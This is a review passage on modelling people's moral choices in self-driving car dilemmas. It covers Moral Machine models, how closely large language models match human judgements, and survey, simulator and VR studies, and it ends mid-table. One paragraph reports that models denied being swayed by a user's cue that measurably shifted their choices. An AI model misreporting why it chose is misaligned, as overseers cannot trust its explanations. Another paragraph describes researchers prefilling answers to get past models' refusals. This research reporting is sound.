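A model with separate weights for each person could beat the ceiling if people disagree consistently. If the same quarter of respondents always save the man, their earlier answers will identify them, but earlier answers won't help if everybody wavers. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, separated these two sources of error by simulating respondents whose weights they knew. Even predictions from the exact weights were sometimes wrong, because the simulated respondents chose at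 random with the probabilities given by the choice rule. A neural network trained on 2,000 of these respondents outperformed a hierarchical Bayesian model when the weights did not follow the bell curve that the Bayesian model assumes. Eight answers from each person made no significant difference to the network's predictions, so its advantage did not come from learning about individuals.

Evidence from real people is mixed on whether a model fitted to one person predicts that person's choices better than a model fitted to everyone. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) reports a Moral Machine study in which small neural networks trained on 30 answers from one person averaged 79% accuracy, against 77% for a network trained on everyone's answers, a difference within the margin of error. With a different type of network, the individual models averaged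 67% and the collective one 77%. Thirty answers are few for a network trained without other people's data, and the hierarchical model is designed to overcome that problem.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, fitted Kim and colleagues' model to data from 201 people who drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose which of two lanes to hit. The model predicted 82% of their choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill let people's weights vary more widely around the group norm. It was highest, at 85.5%, when she also used participants' agreement with general statements, such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others", to set the prior for their weights. The gain varied a lot between splits of the data. These figures don't show that her model is better than Agrawal and colleagues', because her dilemmas were different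 and included only six kinds of character, and people may have agreed more about them.

Sivill also tried the model on 20 more varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, for which she had to devise new features by hand. Accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven, then fell. With eleven, the model could not produce stable estimates. Weights learned from driving dilemmas can help with a new kind of case only after someone has decided which features the two have in common.

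A latent class model is a compromise between using one set of weights for everybody and one for each person. It assumes that people belong to a few classes, each with its own weights, and estimates the classes from their answers. Suppose that three-quarters of people save a boy over a man with probability 0.9 and the rest do so with probability 0.3, so that 75% of all choices favour the boy. If someone saves the man once, the probability that she belongs to the smaller class rises from 0.25 to 0.70, and the probability that she saves the boy next time falls to 0.48. The model can represent two opposed groups, whereas a single bell curve of weights puts most people between them.

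### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

A search through millions of judgements can turn up patterns that arose by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues registered predictions for three of the patterns they had found and tested them in new experiments. They recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 28 dilemmas, including five attention checks.

In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a human (a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man). The researchers also varied the signal and which of the two was in the car's path. Participants saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time and the other humans 79% to 91% of the time. They saved the criminal significantly less often in all 18 comparisons, by about 9 to 24 percentage points, or 11% to 28% in relative terms. Moral Machine respondents had saved criminals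 even less often, 37% to 56% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues call this criminal dehumanization, meaning that people exclude criminals from the principle of saving humans before animals. The experiment alone doesn't establish that, because participants who counted criminals as human but gave them a low moral weight would also save them less often. The fitted model provides better evidence. It had already learned a low weight for criminals from all the dilemmas in which they appeared, but it still overestimated how often people would save them over animals until the researchers removed the human bonus.

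The second experiment was about children who cross illegally. Participants chose whether to save a child or an old person, with or without an adult added to each side. The hybrid model predicts that adding the adults makes no difference, because they cancel out. In the Moral Machine data, they made almost no difference when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when a boy in the car's path was crossing illegally, 64% of respondents saved him if he was alone and 52% if a man was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people, like the law, think a child may not understand that he is doing wrong, while an adult has no such excuse. They call this idea the age of responsibility.

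The new experiment gave weaker support. The differences for illegal crossing were 5 to 8 percentage points, and three of the four were statistically significant. One of the eight comparisons that should have shown no effect also showed a difference of 6 points. The column labels in the published table would reverse the finding, but the text and the Moral Machine data suggest that the labels were swapped.

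A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that the penalty for crossing on red applies per person, regardless of responsibility. Kim and colleagues' model works this way, so it would penalise a child and an adult together twice. But this also implies that adding the adults should help the child when the old person's side is crossing illegally, and in the data it didn't. Pairing the child with a second child would be a more direct test. A per-person penalty would lower support for the pair just as much, whereas if responsibility matters, both children should be excused.

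In the third experiment, participants chose between a man and a woman, or between an athlete and a large person. Respondents to the Moral Machine had tended to favour the woman and the athlete. When the woman or the athlete was in the car's path and there was no signal, participants saved them about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. They saved the others less often than that average. With no signal, 14% saved a man in the car's path, compared with an average of 25% over the legal and illegal cases, and 15% saved a large man, compared with 27%. All four predicted differences were significant. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people assume whoever is in front of the car is at fault, but give the benefit of the doubt to someone they want to save.

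The logistic shape of the choice rule could explain at least part of this gap. A probability of 0.15 corresponds to a U of −1.73. If crossing legally adds 1.8 to U and crossing illegally subtracts 1.8, the probabilities become 0.52 and 0.03, and their average is 0.27, as in the experiment. For someone people save about half the time, the same two changes barely affect the average. Effects this large would therefore make people look biased in how they treat doubtful cases even if they treated everyone alike. This objection applies less to the original finding, because Agrawal and colleagues found it among the errors of a model that already used the logistic curve.

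### A better model of people's prejudices

The third experiment's results may have another explanation, but the fitted weights show that people put a low value on some of the characters. In the final model, an ordinary man has a weight of 0.339, a homeless person 0.208, a large man 0.165 and a criminal −0.093, so adding a criminal to a group makes people slightly less likely to save it. These differences help make the model accurate. In their earlier paper, Agrawal and colleagues also tried a model that gave all humans the same weight and all animals another. It predicted 63.0% of judgements, while a model with a separate weight for each character predicted 73.2%. Some of that ten-point improvement comes from the wish to save children, and some from attitudes to fat and homeless people.

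Fitting a model to people's choices doesn't distinguish moral principles from prejudices, since either will reduce the model's errors if enough people act on it. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes a thought experiment by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, who ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white characters. If the answers were racially biased, adding race as a feature would make a model more accurate, and a neural network would learn the bias without anyone adding that feature.

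An interpretable model at least makes such a bias visible. An engineer could remove the weight for being homeless, but correcting the bias is harder because the final model has more than 200 weights, which don't mean much individually. For example, a dog's weight is 0.333, nearly the same as a man's, only because a separate term represents the preference for humans over animals. Homeless people likewise appear in several terms besides their own. Sivill suggests that such models could help detect prejudice in a group of people or a piece of software.

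Modellers can also leave out the suspect features from the start. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalyses the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine respondents who completed all 13 dilemmas. It builds a moral profile for each respondent by counting how often their choices followed or went against the principles of several ethical theories. The profiles cover age, numbers, species, signals and whether someone is a passenger, but not gender, fitness or social status, because the theories don't distinguish between people on those grounds. Such a profile can't reproduce a respondent's low regard for the homeless, so it will fail to predict the choices that depended on it.

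## Do large language models judge driving dilemmas as people do?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and then tuned to give useful answers. It can read a driving dilemma in plain words and choose an option, although nobody has listed the features it should consider or fitted moral weights to people's choices. Any preference for saving a boy over an old man comes from the text and the tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions in the models' internal activity correspond to broad kinds of moral concern. These directions emerge while the models learn from text, and the later tuning alters some of them. When the researchers changed the activity along these directions, the models' moral behaviour changed predictably.

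A large language model could in principle judge any dilemma that someone can describe, without a modeller devising features by hand, as Sivill did for dilemmas involving coma patients and bear attacks. It is useful for predicting people's judgements only if its own resemble theirs.

### The Moral Machine in words

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models written versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reproduces one of his prompts, which has the same characters as the opening dilemma. The prompt lists who dies if the car stays on course (Case 1) and who dies if it swerves (Case 2). The model has to name the better case and output nothing else.

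A program generates thousands of these dilemmas, and the researcher calculates the model's nine AMCEs, which measure how much each feature changes the probability of being spared. The distance between the model and people is

D = √Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)²

where mₖ is the model's AMCE for feature k and hₖ is the human one. A distance of 0 means that all nine match.

It helps to know what a coin would score. Someone who tossed a coin for every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero, and with the human values rounded to one decimal place, D comes to between 1.1 and 1.2. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models, and many did little better than that:

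| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9–1.0 |
| *A coin (calculated)* | *1.1–1.2* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0 |

Some models were a large distance from people because they had opposite preferences, and others because they had the same preferences much more strongly. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers, with an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians, compared with 0.1 for people. A later version had an AMCE of +0.7. The GPT-4 models agreed with people about sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their AMCEs were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people.

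The measure penalises this second kind of difference heavily. People's AMCE for age is 0.49. A model that always saved the young would have an AMCE of 1, which is 0.51 too high, and a model that chose at random would have an AMCE of 0, which is 0.49 too low. A model that always sides with the majority therefore scores slightly worse than one that chooses at random.

### Are bigger models closer to people?

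Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of models, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. He generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied the same nine factors as the original experiment. Models that write out their reasoning before answering judged only the first 5,000, because they are slow. The distance fell with size S roughly as

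D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in size thus reduces the distance by about 21%, and a model must be about a thousand times larger to halve it. When Takemoto also allowed for differences between model families, the fitted distance fell from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at one trillion. The fitted line crosses the coin's score between 5 and 11 billion parameters.

Model size explains half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance between models' and people's judgements. Release date explained no more of it once size was accounted for, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show. Written reasoning brought models closer to people, mostly small models. Takemoto's estimates imply that it reduces the distance by about 30% for a model of one billion parameters and about 9% for one of 100 billion, with no benefit at around 550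 billion.

Some models don't follow the size trend. In the earlier comparison, Llama 3.1 8B was twice as far from people's judgements as its predecessor of the same size, and the version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters was closer to them than the version with three billion. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are also outsiders' estimates, since their makers don't publish them.

Oh and Demberg found a more serious problem in the 2024 method. The program that generated the dilemmas did not distribute the characters evenly between the two cases. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group about three times out of four, and it favoured pets, old people, men, fit people and people of higher status at about the same rate. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to have strong preferences on all six features, and its distance from people on these features alone would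 be about 1.7. With balanced dilemmas, it would score the same as a model that chose at random.

Some small models do behave like this. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of balanced dilemmas. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still showed preferences on several features after Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto reported. His 2026 study follows the 2024 scenario method and does not mention correcting the imbalance. If the imbalance remained, part of the apparent improvement with model size could come from larger models having a weaker bias towards one label.

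### Does the language matter?

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) removes this problem by presenting each dilemma in both orders. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. Many recent models refuse to choose who should die, so the researchers had the model continue a sentence that had already begun to say whom the car should save. Oh and Demberg regard a refusal as a good response in principle, but it can't be used to calculate an AMCE.

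Jin and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's judgements on six features, using the percentage of choices for each side instead of AMCEs. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3, scored below 0.6. Random choice would score between 0.5 and 0.6, so most of the 19 models were further from people than random choice would be. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest, mainly because it nearly always chose the same side of a given feature. For example, it spared humans over animals 100% of the time.

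Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human preferences, had a distance from them of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It valued animals more when the dilemma was in Georgian or Filipino than in most other languages. Human preferences also vary between countries, but a model that followed that variation would have had a small distance in every language. Models were no worse in languages with few speakers.

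### How stable are the answers?

People's choices on the Moral Machine were about the same whichever side of the screen a picture was on. Oh and Demberg tested whether language models are as consistent by giving four open models the same balanced dilemmas in 16 formats. Among other changes, they swapped the labels or the order of the cases, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and changed punctuation. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of dilemmas. The other three did so for 1.3% or less.

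Requiring sixteen identical answers is a demanding standard that a model could fail because of one odd format, so the results for single features are more informative. Oh and Demberg took dilemmas that differed in only one feature and counted how often Llama 3.1 70B failed to give the same answer to three versions. Random choice would fail 75% of the time. The model failed 16% of the time for humans against pets and 22% for more lives against fewer, but 59% for age and 70% for sex. Its preferences on the first two seem fairly firm, but its preference on sex seems barely consistent across formats. The models did much better when one option killed nobody, so they could evidently follow the instructions.

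In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups to save from death, in dilemmas that did not involve cars. Adding a short cue, such as the user's own preference for one group, shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when the question was repeated without a cue. Of the statistically significant effects, 18% went in the opposite direction to the cue. On some tests, the researchers then asked the models about the cue. In most of the cases where the effect had gone in the opposite direction, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference, so a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence of what produced it.

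A model told that it belongs to a particular group can misrepresent that group's views. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), the prompts told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that they were, for example, "a progressive person" or had a PhD. Political personas changed GPT-4o's answers the most. As a progressive, it reversed its preference for people of high status, which real progressives on the Moral Machine did not do. Its distance from those real progressives was 1.16, about the same as that of random choices, while its distance from people in general was 0.85 without a persona. The persona exaggerated the effect of political views, which barely affect what people choose in these dilemmas.

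### A preference for doing nothing

Many people judge a harm to be worse if someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models had a stronger omission bias than people and, unlike people, tended to answer "no". Fine-tuning causes this tendency, according to the headline of 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when asked whether a car should swerve and when asked whether it should keep its course.

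In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One question asks whether to have the friend do it. The other says the friend is about to do it and asks whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because it favours letting the deer live in the first case and die in the second. Gemma 3 answered "no" to both questions in 55% of pairs at 12 billion parameters and 30% at 27 billion, and Qwen3.5 did so in 27% at 9 billion and 17% at 27 billion. The researchers had selected contentious dilemmas, which raised these rates. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so the test can't distinguish omission bias from a tendency to answer "no".

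In a driving dilemma, doing nothing usually means staying on course, which people favour only slightly. Jin and colleagues noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving" and removed it from their prompts. This gave a cleaner measure of whom the models would save, but the choice to swerve is part of a car's dilemma.

### What would a small distance show?

A future model with a distance of zero and consistent answers in every format would still not necessarily predict any individual's choices well. If three-quarters of people always save the young and a quarter always save the old, a model that saves the young at random 75% of the time matches the average. It would agree with a randomly chosen person 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A model that always saved the young would agree 75% of the time, despite its much larger distance. To do better than either, a model needs information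 about the individual, which the hierarchical model has.

Matching people's answers also wouldn't show that a model reaches them as people do. Journalists and researchers have written a great deal about the Moral Machine's results, and a model trained on this text could learn that people favour the young and apply this to new dilemmas. It could do so even if, as Takemoto argues, his dilemmas have too many possible combinations for a model to have memorised them. A harder test would use findings that the nine averages don't contain. For example, Agrawal and colleagues found that people penalise a boy more for crossing illegally when a man is with him. A language model that reproduced such patterns without having been trained on text about them would be a stronger candidate for an account of human judgement.

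The distance between a model's judgements and people's is even weaker evidence about driving, because the prompts state exactly who will die and the model replies with a word. Ahmad and Takemoto add that a car must decide within milliseconds, that the largest models are too slow for this, and that the small models that might be fast enough generally judge less like people.

### Combining language models with cognitive models

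A language model can also be combined with a theory of moral judgement. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) had the language model InstructGPT follow reasoning steps based on contractualism before it judged whether someone may break a rule. Under that theory, it matters whether breaking the rule defeats its purpose, who gains and who is harmed. The 148 test cases included Hank's offers to damage his neighbour's property, and people jumping a queue. In the queue cases, 88% of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5% would do the same for someone whose flight leaves in three hours.

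With these steps, the model predicted the majority's verdicts better than seven existing language models, improving on them by 6.2% on F1, a score lowered by both missed exceptions and false ones. This suggests that the theory added something the 2022 models lacked. Later models often reason in steps unprompted, so the gain may be smaller now.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) groups situations by how people judged them, and uses a language model only to extract a few features that describe each group. When language models judged the same actions directly, choosing among three verdicts, they generally matched people only 44% to 46% of the time, and a smaller model often failed to return a verdict.

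In a driving dilemma, a language model could read the description, count the children and the people crossing on red, and pass the counts to a model with fitted weights. An engineer could then inspect the weights, and changing a label from "Case 1" to "(A)" would affect the judgement only if it altered the counts. The language model's counts would probably be more stable than its judgements about who should die. But a person would still have to choose which features to count, or check those the language model proposes. Neither of these studies tested the approach on driving dilemmas.

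## Do answers to dilemmas show what people would do or accept on the road?

Researchers test every model described so far against people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas. If those answers depend on how the question is asked, a model could match them perfectly and still poorly predict how people would drive or which cars they would accept. Several groups have changed one part of the question at a time, such as the options or the respondent's place in the scene, to see whether the answers change.

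### What if people can refuse to discriminate?

The Moral Machine did not let visitors say that cars should ignore a pedestrian's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each feature, such as sex or age. About half had to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. When people had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, and about 80% chose it even when the choice was between children and elderly people.

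When two options differ only in the sex of the people at risk, even somebody who barely cares about sex may use it to break the tie. A faint preference that nearly everyone shares can therefore produce choices as lopsided as a strong conviction would, and the choice rule can't distinguish the two. Under that rule, saving women 87.7% of the time implies a difference in utility of almost 2, which looks like a strong preference even if most people barely care.

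The Moral Machine's researchers objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) that the first two options mention killing and the third doesn't. An equally accurate third option would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already asked 843 Americans using a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the first wording, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

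Awad and colleagues also published data from a page that visitors could open after their thirteen dilemmas, with a slider for each of the nine preferences. The midpoint meant no preference. Among 585,531 users, the most common slider positions favoured larger groups, the young, people crossing legally, and humans over pets. The midpoint was most common for sex, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians against passengers, where the dilemmas had revealed only weak preferences. Only status clearly differed between the two, because users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to the midpoint. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, which may have encouraged people to confirm them, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question.

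Both methods support saving more lives, and neither gives much support to a car that considers sex, fitness or status. Their results differ on age, possibly because Bigman and Gray asked about a policy for all cars, while a dilemma describes a single crash. Someone might save the child in a particular crash and still oppose a rule that singles out old people in advance. When Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road, 89.9% chose one that considers only the structure of the situation, such as how many people are in danger, over one that also considers age, sex and status.

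Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the choice, but that a car needs a further rule to decide where to steer. It could choose at random, alternate between staying and swerving, or always stay on course. They offered participants these rules in dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and they found staying on course a more attractive way to achieve it than choosing at random. But none of these rules works in every case. For example, staying on course would kill both a mother and her child when the car could have saved either one by swerving.

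A model of someone with these views needs a weight of zero on who the victims are, perhaps a weight on how many there are, and a weight on swerving. Kim and colleagues' equations have no weight on swerving.

### Would people buy the car they approve of?

Website visitors who choose to sacrifice an imaginary passenger face no consequences themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) examined what happens when the respondent might be the passenger, using six online surveys of Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

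Another 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else. They rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale even when the companion was a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 for one that always protects its passengers, and 19 for one that minimises deaths and would have sacrificed them and their relative. In a separate survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

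Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate this with four car owners. Each owner gets 8 points if all four program their cars to protect the driver, and 16 if all four program them to spare pedestrians. If only one owner spares pedestrians, that owner gets 4 and the others get 12. Each owner does better by protecting himself, whatever the others do.

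A law enforcing the sacrifice could remove the temptation, but when Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed 376 people, average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint in every scenario. In their last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

The researchers conclude that regulation might cause more deaths than it prevents. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose a country with 1,000 road deaths a year would have 100 if everyone switched to self-driving cars, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent 10 of those 100 each year. If the rule discouraged enough buyers to delay the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 90 years to prevent that many deaths.

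That argument holds only if people would refuse to buy the cars, and the surveys are weak evidence that they would. Participants rated an imaginary purchase in 2015, when no such car was for sale, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last. People may also be less selfish than the theory predicts. De Melo and colleagues asked 200 people to program a car with themselves in it, where swerving into a wall meant a 90% risk of serious injury or death for the driver. Some were told that most earlier participants had chosen the wall, and others that few had. Being told that most had chosen it made people more likely to choose it too, but many chose it even after being told that few had. No participant was in danger, so this experiment also measures only what people say they would do.

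The surveys do show that the same people answer "What should the car do?" and "Which car would you buy?" differently, so a model fitted to answers to one question can't be expected to predict answers to the other.

### Do viewpoint and time change the answer?

In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, participants changed their answers when they had to think as customers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) kept the question the same and changed who respondents imagined being. Its seven studies collected more than 12,000 decisions on Moral Machine-style dilemmas.

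In the first study, participants chose whether to sacrifice one pedestrian or one passenger. They had either five or thirty seconds to answer, and imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an onlooker. They sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had five seconds and 36.5% of the time when they had thirty. They did so in 22.8% of the choices made from the pedestrian's viewpoint and 32.4% of those made from the passenger's.

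The effect of time is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers excluded 198 of the 807 participants, because they took at least seven seconds when they should have hurried or less than seven when they had thirty. Naturally quick deciders therefore dropped out of one group and slow deciders out of the other, and quick and slow people may hold different views anyway. The last study avoids this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each judged 28 dilemmas from all three viewpoints, with varying numbers of people on each side, and the researchers excluded nobody. This is how often participants sacrificed the pedestrians:

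| Imagined viewpoint | Up to 60 seconds to decide | Under 5 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43.1% | 32.1% |
| Onlooker | 49.6% | 38.8% |
| Passenger | 57.9% | 54.9% |

Time pressure multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 0.71 in this study, a weaker effect than the 0.44 in the first study. Moving from the pedestrian's viewpoint to the passenger's multiplied the odds by 2.87, which adds 1.05 to U in the choice rule. By comparison, a second passenger in the car adds 0.81, and a pedestrian crossing on red adds 1.29. The viewpoint respondents imagine therefore affects their choices about as much as the facts to which the models give moral weight. The exact sizes are uncertain because the analysis does not seem to account for each person making 84 of the decisions.

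Small details of the pictures also mattered. In a study with 302 participants, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 2.23 times higher if the passenger sat in the back instead of the front left seat, even though the car had no steering wheel. People may have held somebody in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In another study, participants were less likely to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed normally, but the researchers then noticed that the picture didn't make clear whether the red light was for the pedestrian or the car. The Danish study used a clearer picture and found that crossing on red multiplied the pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.63.

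A modeller could add the respondent's viewpoint to the description of each dilemma and estimate a weight for that viewpoint. The model would then predict what people say as passengers, pedestrians or onlookers, but somebody would still have to decide which prediction to use. Onlookers aren't necessarily neutral. In the six online studies taken together, their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who imagined being the passenger. Frank and colleagues suggest this is because most participants often travelled by car.

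### What if nobody is certain to die?

In a real emergency, nobody knows beforehand who will die. De Melo and colleagues replaced certain death with a percentage risk of serious injury or death. Participants programmed their own car to hit either a tunnel wall, which endangered only themselves, or five pedestrians. Most spared the pedestrians, but their choices depended on the risks.

In an experiment with 94 people, the driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants were less willing to hit the wall when the risk was higher. This is a problem for the simplest way of adding risk to the models, multiplying each utility by its probability. Suppose that a participant values avoiding injury at 1 for each of five pedestrians and 3 for herself. If everyone's risk is r, the utility of hitting the wall minus that of hitting the pedestrians is 5r − 3r =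 2r. Her probability of choosing the wall should then rise from 0.55 at a risk of 10% to 0.86 at 90%, rather than fall as the experiment found. People may give extra weight to a grave danger to themselves, or may think that a small risk is worth taking to do the right thing.

The researchers then varied the two risks separately, with 276 new participants. People were more willing to hit the wall when the driver's risk was low and when the pedestrians' risk was high. When the driver's risk was only 10%, it mattered little, since most people chose the wall anyway.

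A third group, of 111 people, could set how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car swerved into the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it. Someone who counted expected injuries would swerve once each pedestrian's risk passed a fifth of the driver's, because there are five pedestrians, while someone who cared only about herself would never swerve. This result is more useful for a model than a choice between two certain deaths, because it describes how people trade one risk against another. But the average can hide disagreement, because it includes participants who would always hit the wall, whose threshold the researchers recorded as 0, and participants who would always hit the pedestrians, whose threshold they recorded as 100.

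### Does driving the car make a difference?

Virtual reality lets researchers study how people drive in dilemmas without endangering anyone. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had participants steer a virtual car towards one of two obstacles, chosen at random from objects, animals and people. They modelled the choices using a logistic choice rule and a value-of-life scale, which gives each kind of obstacle a single number. Pipa (2017), in the conference abstracts *ECEM 2017*, reports that such simple models describe the choices well and that severe time pressure made people less consistent.

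Haste can make choices less consistent, and it can also bias them. If a hurried driver merely makes more mistakes, all her moral weights shrink and her choices move towards 50–50. But in Frank and colleagues' one-against-one dilemmas, time pressure moved choices away from 50–50, towards saving the pedestrian, so it must have done more than add noise. With either effect, a person may act differently in the last second before a crash than she would choose to with time to think. Pipa sees the inconsistency as an argument for having algorithms make such decisions.

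In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) tested 189 people, who had four seconds to change lanes before losing control of the car. When participants had to hit either one adult or a group of two, four or six, they hit the single adult 95.4% of the time. Most did so even when that adult was on the pavement and the group was in the road. In that case, 85% swerved to save two people and about 92% to save three or more. Only 2.6% of participants never drove onto the pavement.

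In a driving simulation by Bergmann and colleagues, participants on a mountain road could save a group only by driving towards a chasm. To save two people, 52% did so, and about 70% did so to save five or more. Across group sizes, 39% always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, and 17% did so only once the group reached a certain size. This is more self-sacrifice than one would expect, given that participants in a study by Bonnefon and colleagues said they wouldn't buy a car that would sacrifice them to save others. But the screen went black before any impact, and Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation may not trigger the instinct to survive.

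Their results also allow a rough check of whether one number per person is enough. About 90% of participants saved a child instead of an adult, and 72% saved an adult instead of an elderly person. On a single scale with the logistic choice rule, those differences add up, so 96% should save a child instead of an elderly person, but about 90% did. The gap is wider for a kneeling man, whom the researchers included because his lower head was more exposed. Of the participants, 62% saved him instead of a standing adult, which implies that 81% should save him instead of an elderly person, but only 67% did. A single scale gets the order right but exaggerates the larger differences. That could happen if participants disagree about how much age matters, which separate weights for each participant could represent, or if they judged the elderly man to be fragile too.

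Realism may not change the answers much if the facts of the dilemma stay the same. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written descriptions of traffic dilemmas in two studies and found only minor shifts in people's choices. Participants found it easier to put themselves in the realistic scenes (5.1 out of 7) than in the written ones (4.2). The similarity in choices suggests that cheap surveys can stand in for expensive simulations, but it doesn't show that either can stand in for a real road, where the driver's own life is at risk.

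### What matters in ordinary traffic?

Most driving involves no choice between deaths. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge everyday episodes such as speeding up at a yellow light. They used the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which divides a moral judgement into the agent's character and intentions, whether the deed follows the rules, and the consequences. These parts correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Each part can be good or bad, which gives eight versions of any story. In one, a caring mother driving her child to school speeds up to beat a red light and arrives safely, so the agent and the consequence are good but the deed is bad.

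In the first study, 457 professional ethicists each judged two such episodes, presented as text or video clips. In the second, 146 students untrained in moral philosophy each watched fifteen clips on a 360-degree screen. Both groups rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points each part added when it was good instead of bad. The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.

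| Difference between the stories | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
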